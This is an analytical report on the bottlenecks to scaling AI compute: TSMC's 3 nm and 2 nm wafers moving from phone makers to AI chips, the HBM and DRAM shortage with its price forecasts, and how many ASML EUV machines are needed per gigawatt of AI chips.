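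The world produced about 3.8 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2025. With more N3 and the first large volumes of 2 nm, output may have reached 4.5 to 5 million in 2026. On those assumptions, AI's share of that output was a little over 30%. This estimate is crude, and part of the increase from 12% comes from counting CPUs and networking chips. Even so, AI's share of leading-edge wafers could probably still triple, while its share of N3 could not double.

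### What happened to phone processors

Chiam and colleagues calculated how many AI chips TSMC could make if it shifted some N3 wafers from phone makers to AI companies. They expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026.

- Moving 5% of these, about 22,000 wafers, would give roughly 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s.
- Moving 25%, about 109,000 wafers, would give roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s.

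The larger case implies only six or seven Rubins per wafer, which seems low. A Rubin contains two large processor dies, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so each wafer should yield perhaps 20 working GPUs. The estimate may include the N3 wafers needed for the CPUs and switches that accompany each GPU, or allow for wafers started too late to become finished GPUs in 2026. If it does neither, the same wafers could make about three times as many Rubins, given enough memory and packaging.

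Moving a quarter of the N3 wafers used for phone chips to AI chips would have raised AI's N3 supply by about a tenth in 2026. Moving all of them would have raised it by about 40%, a gain AI companies could make only once.

TSMC has reason to favour AI customers because their large dies and complicated packaging bring in more revenue, and because they make commitments years ahead. It also decides who gets wafers more by allocating them than by raising prices. Wei said in July that customers could not survive if TSMC raised prices four- or fivefold, and TechNode reported that N3 prices were expected to rise only about 15% in the second half of 2026. A phone maker willing to pay somewhat more may therefore still not get the wafers it wants.

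Phone sales were also weakening, partly because memory had become expensive. Phone companies had ordered parts for slight growth in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10%. So some of the wafers that moved to AI were ones phone makers would have cancelled anyway.

TSMC's accounts show how the balance changed in a year. TSMC's quarterly release and BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* give the percentages for 2025, and the October call gives those for 2026. TSMC's high-performance computing category covers AI accelerators, other data-centre chips and PC processors.

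| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| High-performance computing | 57% ($18.9 billion) | 68% ($31.8 billion) |
| Smartphones | 30% ($9.9 billion) | 21% ($9.8 billion) |
| 5 nm, share of wafer revenue | 37% | 28% |
| 3 nm, share of wafer revenue | 23% | 33% |
| 2 nm, share of wafer revenue | None | 8% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by nearly a third, but TSMC earned about as much from them as before. High-performance computing accounted for almost all of the revenue growth. Across the whole company, then, AI has mostly taken the new capacity, while phone makers' spending has stayed flat. Phone makers are probably getting fewer wafers for that money, since N3 prices have risen and 2 nm wafers cost more than older ones.

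The effect has also varied among phone makers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Apple and Nvidia still dominated TSMC's most advanced capacity. Other phone companies have less bargaining power. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) found that makers of phone processors were moving their best models to 2 nm mainly to escape the crowded N3 lines.

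That move makes AI's advance on N3 look larger than it is. When a phone maker leaves N3 for 2 nm as planned, AI's share of N3 rises even though the phone maker hasn't given up any leading-edge wafers. Chiam and colleagues say such planned moves account for part of the rise in AI's share to 86%, though they think the N3 shortage has brought some of the moves forward.

### How much is left to take

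If N3 capacity averages 160,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a little over 200,000 in 2027, output grows about 1.3-fold. AI's estimated share of that output rises about 1.4-fold, from just under 60% to 86%. AI's supply of N3 wafers would therefore grow about 1.8-fold (1.3 × 1.4). A little under half of the increase would come from wafers that had gone to other customers, and the rest from new capacity. After 2027, further growth in AI's share could increase its supply by at most another factor of 1.16, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

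TSMC is now building much more capacity. RTÉ's *TSMC expects AI megatrend to strengthen, as profit blows past forecasts* put TSMC's planned capital spending for 2025 at up to $42 billion. The budget for 2026 is $60 to $64 billion, about 50% more, although Wei said higher machine prices explained some of the July increase. TSMC kept that budget in October even as it raised its sales forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has not given a figure for 2027, but analysts' forecasts average about $75 billion.

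In October TSMC also announced another N3 fab in Tainan, Taiwan, to start volume production in the first half of 2028. It now plans to open four more N3 fabs in 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis made its model before this announcement, so AI may get more N3 wafers in those years than the model implies, even if AI's share of N3 wafers turns out lower.

The size of the remaining shortage is uncertain. In November 2025, Wei estimated that major customers planned to use about three times as much advanced capacity as TSMC had, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*. In July 2026, an analyst asked whether demand at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%, and Wei said only that the gap was "very big". Customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Wei seems to be aware of this. He said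 that every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now sends its own staff to check that American data centres are ready for the chips.

The 2 nm process, N2, is the next large source of wafers and entered volume production at the end of 2025. TSMC expects its yearly capacity to more than double in 2027. 정 reports a much smaller rise in monthly capacity, from 90,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 110,000 by mid-2027. Both can be true because N2 was still starting up for much of 2026, so its output that year was far below twelve times its December capacity.

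So far N2 is following the same course as N3, only faster. Phones were again among the first users, but cloud companies were already competing for N2 wafers in the summer of 2026. AMD's MI400 accelerator uses N2 for its main computing dies, about a year after the process entered volume production. AI took about three years to become the largest user of N3. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, expects the shortage to make phone companies split their products between N2 and older processes through 2027.

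AI companies can still gain N2 wafers by displacing phones, and they can take over some of the 5 nm and N3 capacity that other products use. But the earlier they adopt a new process, the less time phone makers have to gain a share of its capacity that AI can later take over. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the successor to N2, in 2028, and already reports strong interest from both phone and AI customers. If AI takes most of A14's capacity from the start, its supply of A14 wafers can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity.

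## Why memory is the tightest supply

AI companies can still take more processor wafers from phone and PC makers, but they already use nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). More HBM has to come from new fabs or from wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM. A gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer area as three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so switching wafers to HBM takes a lot of memory away from phones, PCs and servers. New fabs are scarce because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building them.

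### Why accelerators need HBM

An accelerator rereads the model for every token it generates, so it needs fast memory. HBM is faster than ordinary DRAM because it has far more wires to the processor. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, compared HBM4 with DDR5 over the same 11 to 13 millimetres of a processor's edge. HBM4 is the generation used in Nvidia's Rubin, and DDR5 is the current standard for servers and PCs.

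| Memory | Bits per transfer | Transfers per second | Data per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 10 billion | About 2.5 terabytes |
| DDR5, wider connection | 128 | 8 billion | 128 gigabytes |
| DDR5, narrower connection | 64 | 8 billion | 64 gigabytes |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. HBM4 is 20 to 40 times faster.

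An HBM4 stack holds about 36 gigabytes of model data and can deliver all of it in 14 milliseconds, fast enough for about 70 tokens a second. DDR5 on the same length of chip edge would need 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to deliver the same data, which allows two to four tokens a second. Both token rates understate total output because real systems serve many users each time they read the model.

Designers can't close the gap by adding more DDR5 connections, because the edge of the die doesn't have enough room for them. The largest single die measures 26 by 33 millimetres. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that memory can occupy only two of the die's four sides, since the other two carry data to the rest of the system.

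An accelerator with ordinary DRAM would therefore have plenty of memory, but most of its computing power would sit idle waiting for data. Filling the extra memory with more users would not help much, because the accelerator would have to read each added user's conversation too, which would slow down every token further.

Slower memory might suit AI agents that work for hours without supervision, but Patel doubts that customers want a slower service. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model four- or fivefold by running it at about half speed on its existing HBM, yet Anthropic does not sell this option. His argument depends on customers' preferences, which could change if HBM became expensive enough.

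Two other kinds of memory could replace some HBM. One is GDDR7, which graphics cards use. It takes 1.7 times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, while HBM takes four times as much, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices. GDDR7 could suit processing long inputs, where the chip's FLOP/s is the limit. But it is also a form of DRAM, and AI demand for it has surged too. The other is SRAM, the memory built into the processor itself, which is extremely fast but takes up far more room per bit. Relying on it would require many more leading-edge processor wafers, which are also in short supply.

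### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes so much silicon

An HBM stack has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die. Vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data up through the stack and take up space that could have held memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare SK Hynix's HBM3, which holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, with its ordinary DDR4, which holds 0.296. HBM therefore needs about 1.85 times as much area per bit, even if every die works.

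One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so the risk grows with each layer. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of 8-layer stacks survive, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks do. Dividing 1.85 by 0.89 to account for the failed 12-layer stacks gives a ratio of about 2.1. Chiam and colleagues put the actual ratio at about three. Most of the difference probably comes from dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the larger yield problem.

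Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. HBM4 has about twice as many data connections as the previous generation, and Nvidia wants each one to carry about 11 gigabits a second. Memory makers struggle to reach that speed without discarding too many chips.

A memory maker also needs extra equipment before it can switch wafers to HBM, mainly tools to etch and fill the vertical wires and precise bonders to join the dies. Few companies make the bonders. SK Hynix bought all of its HBM bonders from Hanmi until late 2024, when it placed a large order with a rival. Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's fabs the following April. SK Hynix could have run for only weeks or months without them, and it placed a small order with Hanmi to get them back.

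### What each accelerator costs other users

At a ratio of three to one, every extra gigabyte of HBM leaves three gigabytes less memory for everyone else. The next table uses that ratio for Nvidia's chips up to the B300 and a ratio of four to one for the Rubin chips, which have HBM4 or HBM4E. The last column divides the result by 12 gigabytes, the amount of memory in a recent iPhone.

| Chip | HBM | Ordinary DRAM from the same wafers | Equivalent in iPhones |
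|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 240 GB | 20 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 240 GB | 20 |
| GB200 | 192 GB | 576 GB | 48 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 864 GB | 72 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 96 |
| Rubin Ultra (2025 plan) | 1,024 GB | 4,096 GB | 341 |

AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well. Nvidia's Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. With one Vera for every two Rubins, that adds 768 gigabytes per Rubin and brings the total to the equivalent of 160 iPhones.

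Part of the increase reflects faster chips. A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it has 77 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the H100 itself. But the B300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and about the same peak speed with 16-bit numbers. A fixed supply of HBM therefore provides a third fewer H100-equivalents if it goes into B300s instead of GB200s, although each B300 can handle longer conversations or larger models.

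AMD is also increasing memory by 50% from its MI350 to its MI400, and Google and Amazon are moving from 8-layer to 12-layer stacks. Patel and colleagues argue that developers soon fill any extra memory with larger models and longer inputs. Designers could install less memory if HBM became too scarce, so these increases are not a fixed technical requirement.

### Memory's share of the cost

HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimated how much the four largest accelerator designers spent on each component every quarter. Memory's share of this spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and processor dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports a 90% interval of 54 to 73% for the late-2025 memory share, accounting for uncertainty in all the components.

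The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM. These figures cover only the cost of making the chips, not the rest of the data centre or the designers' profits.

Buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips in 2025, and the HBM in them cost chip designers roughly $32 billion, or about a sixth of that. If the price of HBM doubled and the designers passed on the increase without a markup, AI chips would cost about a sixth more. A company that badly needs the chips could pay that, but a maker of cheap phones is much less able to absorb higher memory prices.

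### How the shortage developed

Memory was a buyer's market at the start of 2025. I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* reported TrendForce's forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would fall 8 to 13% in the first quarter. As late as September, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted that prices would rise until the end of the year and then fall as new capacity opened.

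Demand from AI servers proved that forecast wrong. DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, according to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional*. OpenAI reportedly signed agreements that year for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the American think tank CSIS, equates to about 40% of world output. The agreements set a maximum, and OpenAI may buy much less.

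In the first quarter of 2026, average DRAM prices rose above the highest scenario analysts had modelled, according to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026). TrendForce's forecast for the second quarter comes from TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, its forecast for the third from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and the later forecasts below from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

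| Quarter | Forecast rise in ordinary DRAM prices over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | Up to 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

At the top of each forecast range, prices would have risen 2.2-fold in the last nine months of 2026. The forecasts for 2027 have prices rising another 8 to 31% over the year. Micron's results roughly match the third-quarter forecast, as DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage in the quarter that ended around August.

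The rise in ordinary DRAM prices also weakened memory makers' incentive to produce HBM. TrendForce (2025) found that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. *Memory's $200B Inflection*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, later described ordinary DRAM as approaching $1.20 to $1.30 per gigabit, close to the price of HBM3E. Since a gigabit of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, a maker selling both at the same price per gigabit earns a third as much from each HBM wafer.

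Chiam and colleagues therefore expected that AI companies would have to pay more for HBM in their 2027 contracts. TrendForce's November forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027 supports this. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of memory in a Rubin would cost about $7,000 to $12,700, compared with $2,900 at $1.25 per gigabit.

### Contracts, phones and PCs

Large buyers responded by reserving memory years ahead. As of July, Samsung was moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). By the end of September, Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its talks with customers were about 2028. Many of Micron's contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer has to pay even if it no longer wants the memory (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

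These contracts concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. If demand exceeds supply by 10% and contract customers receive everything they ordered, equal to 70% of supply, the other buyers want 40% of supply but get only 30%, a quarter less than they want. Companies that buy memory chips and assemble them into modules for PCs are especially exposed. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cites one of them, Team Group, on the expected effect of the contracts in 2027.

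Patel estimated that the cost of an iPhone's DRAM rose from about $50 to $150 when memory prices tripled. He expected storage chips and Apple's margin to bring the increase for buyers to about $250. Cheap phones have smaller margins, and memory makes up more of their cost. His analysts found that Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting production of low-end and mid-range phones by half. The memory in some of the cheapest electronics came to cost more than the product's selling price, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*.

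PC buyers are paying more too. The research firm IDC forecast in June that the average PC would cost 17% more in 2026. Even cloud companies have economised by moving some servers from 96- or 128-gigabyte memory modules to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones.

Memory also takes up a growing share of AI investment. Patel put it at about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027, with total capital spending growing 50% in 2027. By these estimates, for every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else, including processors, buildings and power. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else, so non-memory spending would fall by 9%.

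That seems implausible while TSMC is selling every advanced wafer it can make. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for 2027 memory sales but still expects DRAM sales of $1,153 billion, up 69%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Even if memory's share is below 68%, higher memory prices leave less of each year's budget for additional chips.

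### How much memory phones and PCs can give up

Chiam and colleagues estimated how much DRAM a 10, 25 or 50% fall in consumer device shipments would free in 2026. They note that the 25% case would free bits equal to nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. This comparison overstates the gain, because the freed wafers would produce only a third or a quarter as many bits if memory makers used them for HBM. The last column of this table corrects for that. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

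| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed | Share of all DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 exabytes | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 3.5 exabytes | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 6.9 exabytes | 14% | 40–53% |

Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10 to 15%, and thought that memory makers had already planned for one. Patel, from the same firm, expected a much larger fall in phone sales, from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. But he expected the cuts to fall mainly on cheap phones, which contain less memory, so the amount of DRAM used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than phone sales.

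If halving consumer shipments frees 14% of DRAM, consumer devices use about 28% of it. This is consistent with CSIS's forecast that data centres will take about 70% of memory output in 2026. Even if the world stopped making phones and PCs and AI companies took over the entire consumer share, the freed wafers would at most roughly double 2026's HBM supply, adding 80 to 107%.

They could also take wafers from ordinary servers. On these estimates, HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits sold in 2026 but uses 22 to 28% of the DRAM wafers, so in principle its share of wafers could rise about fourfold. In practice, its share could still grow, but the limit is well below 100% because AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM and cloud companies are replacing many old servers.

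### When the shortage might end

TrendForce became more cautious about demand in November. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, gives the firm's reasons. Changes in US policy might slow data centre construction, and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies. International tensions could also affect the supply of advanced chips and the rental of computing power.

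Some Chinese cloud companies had already cut their orders for server memory. North American companies bought much of the supply this freed, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), so DRAM makers lost few sales. Makers of NAND flash, the chips that store files, did not find enough new buyers, and TrendForce expects flash prices to start falling much earlier than DRAM prices.

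*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported Team Group's outlook in November, and *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026) reported UBS's outlook in July. The table lists both alongside the other forecasts and each forecaster's interest.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Worst in 2027, lasting to 2030 | Sells memory |
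| Samsung, in Chen | Worse in 2027 than 2026, lasting through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Micron, in Swain | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, with no end in sight | Sells memory |
| Team Group, in Herbst | Worst through mid-2027, balance unlikely before late 2028 | Buys chips and sells modules |
| UBS, in Zafar | Demand outpaces supply by 17 percentage points through 2027 | Advises investors |
| Goldman Sachs, in 第一财经 | 2027 perhaps the tightest year in fifteen, caution about 2028 | Advises investors |
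| Counterpoint, in EconoTimes | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research |
| TrendForce, in GeekRadar | Prices flat in late 2027, first fall in early 2028, or late 2027 if demand weakens | Sells market research |

Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, compared TrendForce's forecast with those of the memory makers. The makers know their orders and construction plans best, but they also benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts at high prices. Amir (2026), in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, noted that Samsung's profits were rising when it gave its warning.

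Research firms have less to gain from a long shortage, but their record is poor. TrendForce's September 2025 prediction proved wrong within months. Its new forecast is about prices, which can level off or dip slightly while memory remains scarce and expensive. Prices could stop rising in late 2027, as TrendForce expects, with supply still tight in 2028, as Samsung and Micron expect.

A shortage through most of 2027 is the safest of these predictions, because few new fabs can add supply before then. Predictions for 2028 depend largely on whether AI spending keeps growing. SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 is the least certain, because memory makers could still decide to build more fabs.

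### Why memory makers did not build earlier

The memory industry has long gone through booms and busts. One company's DRAM is a close substitute for another's, so prices rise steeply in a shortage and collapse in a glut. When prices are high, all the makers build new fabs at about the same time, and those fabs start production together some years later. If that output exceeds demand, prices fall below cost and the makers stop building, which leads to the next shortage.

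The present shortage began with the last of these busts. Memory makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new fabs for three or four years. AI models that work through long problems need much more memory, and SemiAnalysis was predicting a surge in demand in 2024. But this demand took about a year to affect prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to begin construction. Prices were still falling at the start of 2025, so a new fab would have looked like a poor investment.

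Because a fab takes about two years to build, Patel expects no significant new space for tools until late 2027 or 2028. In March, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) also identified a lack of cleanroom space as the main limit. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan to avoid part of the wait. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said a new fab's output becomes significant only a few quarters after production starts.

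Chinese companies could add to the supply sooner. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has stockpiled tools and is expanding quickly. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its capacity for the vertical wiring in HBM to match Micron's by the end of that year. But CXMT was starting with HBM2, which is several generations behind the HBM in current Nvidia chips. It may do more to relieve the shortage of ordinary DRAM than of HBM, if foreign buyers are willing and able to use its chips.

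Each new memory fab costs $15 to $20 billion, and several makers are now building. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that they will end up with too much capacity. The makers are better protected than in earlier cycles because customers have promised to pay under multi-year contracts. But these contracts have not yet been through a downturn, and a cloud company in financial trouble might try to renegotiate.

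A memory glut in 2028 or 2029 would help AI companies at first by making HBM cheaper, and growth in compute could speed up just before 2030. But if falling prices led memory makers to cancel fabs again, the next shortage could arrive in the early 2030s, when AI's share of other components may have little room left to grow. The long-term growth of memory supply therefore depends on how much memory makers invest during a downturn as well as on what they are building now.

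### Whether 3D DRAM could help after 2030

Memory makers hope to fit much more memory on each wafer with 3D DRAM, which would stack many layers of memory cells inside one die, as NAND flash already does. Each pass through an EUV machine would then produce many more bits. HBM also uses stacking, but it stacks finished dies that each have a single layer of cells.

Patel describes a two-step industry plan. The first step is a more compact memory cell, known as 4F². Engineers measure a cell's area in squares as wide as the smallest feature they can print. A 4F² cell would take up four of these squares instead of today's six, so 1.5 times as many cells would fit in the same area. The second step is 3D DRAM, which Patel thinks is very likely to arrive by the end of this decade or early in the next.

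Memory makers disagree about the first step, the 4F² cell. CXMT is pursuing it, but according to a headline in 第一财经, Micron's president said in October 2026 that his company had studied it for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it. Micron may therefore have to get more out of its present cells until 3D DRAM is ready.

Even a successful 3D DRAM design would take time to affect supply. Making 3D DRAM requires a different mix of tools, with many more deposition and etching machines, so makers would have to refit their fabs extensively. A fab normally loses output during such a conversion. If volume production began around 2030, most of the world's DRAM capacity would probably still be used for conventional DRAM for some years.

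3D DRAM would also increase capacity more than bandwidth. Putting more bits in a die does not by itself move them to the processor faster, and accelerators need HBM mainly for its bandwidth. The larger benefit to AI might be indirect. If phones, PCs and servers could get their memory from far fewer wafers, memory makers could use the freed wafers for HBM without causing a shortage elsewhere. That could relieve the memory limit in the early to mid-2030s if the makers invest in the new equipment during the next downturn.

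## How fast lithography machines and fabs can be added

New memory fabs and new processor fabs compete for the same EUV machines from ASML, which expects to ship about 65 in 2026 and is considering roughly 110 in 2028. If shipments then levelled off, the world's stock of EUV machines would grow by only about 15% a year in the early 2030s. Faster machines could make wafer output grow somewhat faster than that. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and to sustain that rate, most of the growth would have to come from sources other than new machines.

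### What an EUV machine does

For each layer of a chip's circuits, a tool coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the wafer from a mask, which works like a stencil, and other tools etch the pattern or fill it with material. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 exposures, according to Patel. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines do the 20 finest, and older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines do the rest.

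EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the light in the best DUV machines. EUV machines produce it by hitting each falling droplet of tin with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light.

Glass would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which together absorb most of it. Each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light that reaches it, according to Larry Melvin, an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys, quoted in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Melvin gives the number of mirrors as six, which would leave less than 5% of the light (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful to expose wafers quickly.

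In each exposure, the machine moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions and prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. It takes dozens of exposures to cover the wafer. Patel says the platforms carrying the mask and the wafer accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Even so, each layer has to line up with the one below it to within about 3 nm.

### Why ASML can't quickly make more of them

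The main parts of a lithography machine come from several places. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, and a site in Connecticut makes the platform that moves the mask. The wafer platform and the mirrors come from Europe, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors.

The mirrors are especially hard to make in larger numbers. Zeiss coats each one with many extremely thin layers, and a slight flaw in the coating or curvature can ruin it. Patel recalls about 18 mirrors in each machine and Melvin gives six, perhaps because they are counting different parts of the optics. At 110 machines a year, Zeiss would have to make between 660 and 2,000 mirrors. That is too few for ordinary mass production, and the work depends on specialists who take a long time to train. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 of these specialists.

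ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer in several planes. Its engineers then reassemble and retest it, and the whole process takes many months. More than 10,000 companies contribute to each machine, counting the suppliers of ASML's suppliers, and a shortage at any important one can delay it.

Many of these companies have also been reluctant to expand because they remember earlier busts. In Patel's March 2026 account, AI developers know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and each company further back in the supply chain plans for fewer still. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each cut the forecast they received by 10%, Zeiss would prepare for 66% of what the developers had asked for. Patel thought ASML's suppliers regarded growth from 60 to 100 machines a year as a big expansion, while he believed the world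 needed a couple of hundred.

### From one gigawatt of chips to a number of machines

Patel measures AI chips in gigawatts, the electrical capacity of the data centres that would house them. He estimated how many wafers it takes to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips and how often each wafer has to pass through an EUV machine.

| Wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin | Number | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes in total |
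|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm and DRAM | 6,000 and 170,000 | About 5 on average | 0.9 million |
| All | 231,000 | About 9 on average | 2 million |

He gives the total of 2 million but doesn't split up the second row, so that row's average of five passes comes from what remains after subtracting the 3 nm wafers.

He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it completes about 590,000 passes:

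75 wafers × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 EUV machines for each gigawatt of chips made in a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines. Adding 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, with shipments rising gradually to 100 in 2030, brings the total to about 700. Those machines could support 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none of them made chips for phones, PCs or ordinary servers.

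The assumed speed looks reasonable given fab output in 2025. Fabs made 3.8 million wafers at 5 nm and 3 nm that year. If each wafer needed no more than 20 passes, this work would have occupied at most 130 machines. Memory, 7 nm and 2 nm chips, and development work could plausibly have used the other 120 to 170.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants about 52 gigawatts of computing power a year by 2030, roughly a quarter of the 200-gigawatt maximum. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk has talked of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together these come to about 256 gigawatts a year, more than the maximum, without counting Meta, China or anyone else.

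AI chip output could still grow quickly before 2030. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, so reaching 200 gigawatts in 2030 would mean a tenfold rise in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. On his figures, the number of machines only doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. The remaining factor of five would come from AI's share of EUV passes rising from about 20% to 100%. These numbers exclude chips installed outside the United States in 2026, and counting them would raise AI's current share and leave less room for growth.

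### What could move the limit

Patel deliberately left out improvements to the machines, and some of the other inputs could change too. The next table varies these inputs one at a time, then combines three of the changes. The changes are illustrative and meant to be plausible in size.

| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Most that 700 machines could support |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |
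| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 2.6 | 267 |
| 25 passes for a 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 4.0 | 176 |
| 7 passes for a DRAM wafer instead of 5 | 4.1 | 171 |
| All three changes | 3.4 | 204 |
| A third as many 3 nm wafers | 2.2 | 316 |

Moderately more complicated wafers would thus offset almost all of a one-third increase in speed. The table leaves out the extra computing power that a process with more EUV layers would normally get out of each wafer.

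ASML is working to make its machines faster by doubling the power of their light source from about 500 to 1,000 watts. It also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in use. In a July 2026 company video transcribed by AllMind, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said many of these upgrades are largely software, so customers get more wafers without a long interruption. Demand for these upgrades is strong. Service and upgrades together brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales.

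But smaller patterns can slow the machines down. The lithography specialist Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that finer features need more light per square centimetre, because random variation blurs the pattern when there is too little light. Delivering more light takes longer unless the source becomes more powerful, so some of the gain from a brighter source may go into keeping finer patterns accurate.

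DRAM makers are also adding EUV layers. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors, quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures of the same layer with a single EUV exposure on their newer processes because it costs less. This reduces the need for DUV machines and increases the need for EUV machines. Since a gigawatt of Rubin takes three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm wafers, one extra EUV exposure on each DRAM wafer adds as much EUV demand as three on each 3 nm wafer.

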